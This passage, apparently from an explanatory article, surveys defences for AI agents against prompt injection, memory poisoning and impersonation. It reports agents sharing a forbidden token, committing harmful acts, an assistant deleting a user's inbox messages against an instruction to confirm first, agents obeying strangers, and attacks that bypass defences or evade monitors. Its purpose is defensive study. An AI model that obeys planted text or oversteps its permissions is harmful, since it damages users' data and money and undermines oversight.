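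The effect of instructions is easier to see. When AE Studio threatened agents with replacement, their behavior changed within a single task, with no further training. The other agents around them also affected behavior. Some agents that committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful acts a day in a town where every agent ran on the same model almost stopped when Emergence put them among other models, although Grok agents remained the most likely to break the law. The Gemini agent that adopted the attacker's style had also copied it from the messages around it.

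Someone designing a defender would need different remedies for these sources. Changing the instructions might undo the effect of a threat in a prompt, but it would do less about a habit the model learned in training.

### Limiting what an agent can do

AE Studio's agents had a written rule not to share the token, and some shared it anyway. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes a similar failure without any attacker. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told an assistant called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in Yue's inbox. Emergence concludes that protection should be part of the system around the agent, so an agent that misjudges a message or ignores its own judgement still can't run a stranger's code or pay an unknown account.

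Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built such a system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where an agent will read it, in the hope that the agent will treat it as an instruction. Suppose that a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a landlord. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan: find the invoice, read the amount and pay the landlord's saved account.
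2. A second model reads the email and extracts the amount. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the email can't make it do anything else.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. If an account number came from the email, a rule can block the payment or ask the user to approve it.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The drop is modest, but someone has to write the rules, and no rule about payments will stop an agent from accepting a false memo as true and passing it on. In the example, the attacker could also still inflate the amount. People may resist stricter limits too because, as Krebs on Security points out, OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's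 digital life.

Defences that depend on recognising malicious text have done worse against attackers that adapt. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed attacks around each of eight defences against prompt injection and got past all of them, with success rates above 50%.

### Keeping strangers' words out of memory

The link that an agent reopened after 46 hours shows why memory needs its own protection. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested agents' memory with 16 attacks that arrived by email or calendar invitation. Each agent began with memories of an ordinary five-day working week. With no defence active, the agents saved the planted content 98% of the time, and an innocent request later activated it 60% of the time on average. Only the two memory systems that rewrite material before storing it sometimes failed to save the planted content. Attacks succeeded least often, 28% of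 the time, against one of these systems paired with a Llama model. Rewriting may therefore remove some attacks by accident, but it is not a reliable filter.

A long delay between reading and acting offers less safety than it appears to. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) compares two ways of measuring the distance between an untrusted message and a sensitive action. If an agent saves a note from a malicious page and uses it to make a payment 20 steps later, the page and the payment are about 20 steps apart, but the path from page to note to payment has only two links.

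The second distance was shorter for 96.9% of the 454 such pairs on AgentDojo, typically by nine steps. It can never be longer than the first, because it counts all the same links and adds some. It also traces only where influence could have travelled, and doesn't show that the message caused the action. Still, a monitor that looks only at an agent's last few steps would miss many of these routes.

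Agents that share files can spread planted content. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 30 people and their assistants, and placed an attack in three files held by different assistants. In 12 runs, the attack spread until it had infected every assistant it could reach. Clearing one agent's memory would give little protection, because a colleague's file could reinfect it. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise argues that auditing or disabling memory is not enough.

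Emergence's researchers recommend separating agents' memories and tools more strictly and running longer security tests, according to Techno-Science. For example, a system could keep strangers' messages in a store that an agent may quote from but not take commands or payment details from. The Mistral agents could then have filed their technical documentation there without harm. The experiment supports the recommendation only by showing what happened in towns without such separation.

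### Knowing who is speaking

Verifying identity would stop only some of these attacks. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some accepted a false identity. If orders required a signature that only the owner's account can produce, software could reject the others without relying on the agent's judgment. In the towns, the same check would have exposed the phishing message sent in a resident's name and the memo attributed to the administration. It would not have stopped the anonymous first wave or residents who repeated the attacker's claims under their own names.

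The invented reviewers in the AISI incident are a harder case. Each message did come from the account it was posted under, so a signature on it would have looked valid. The maintainer needed to know whether the accounts belonged to different people. Proving that would require linking accounts to people, which many open-source volunteers would object to, and a human attacker could still recruit a friend. For the maintainer's decision, testing the code was easier and more informative than finding out who had praised it.
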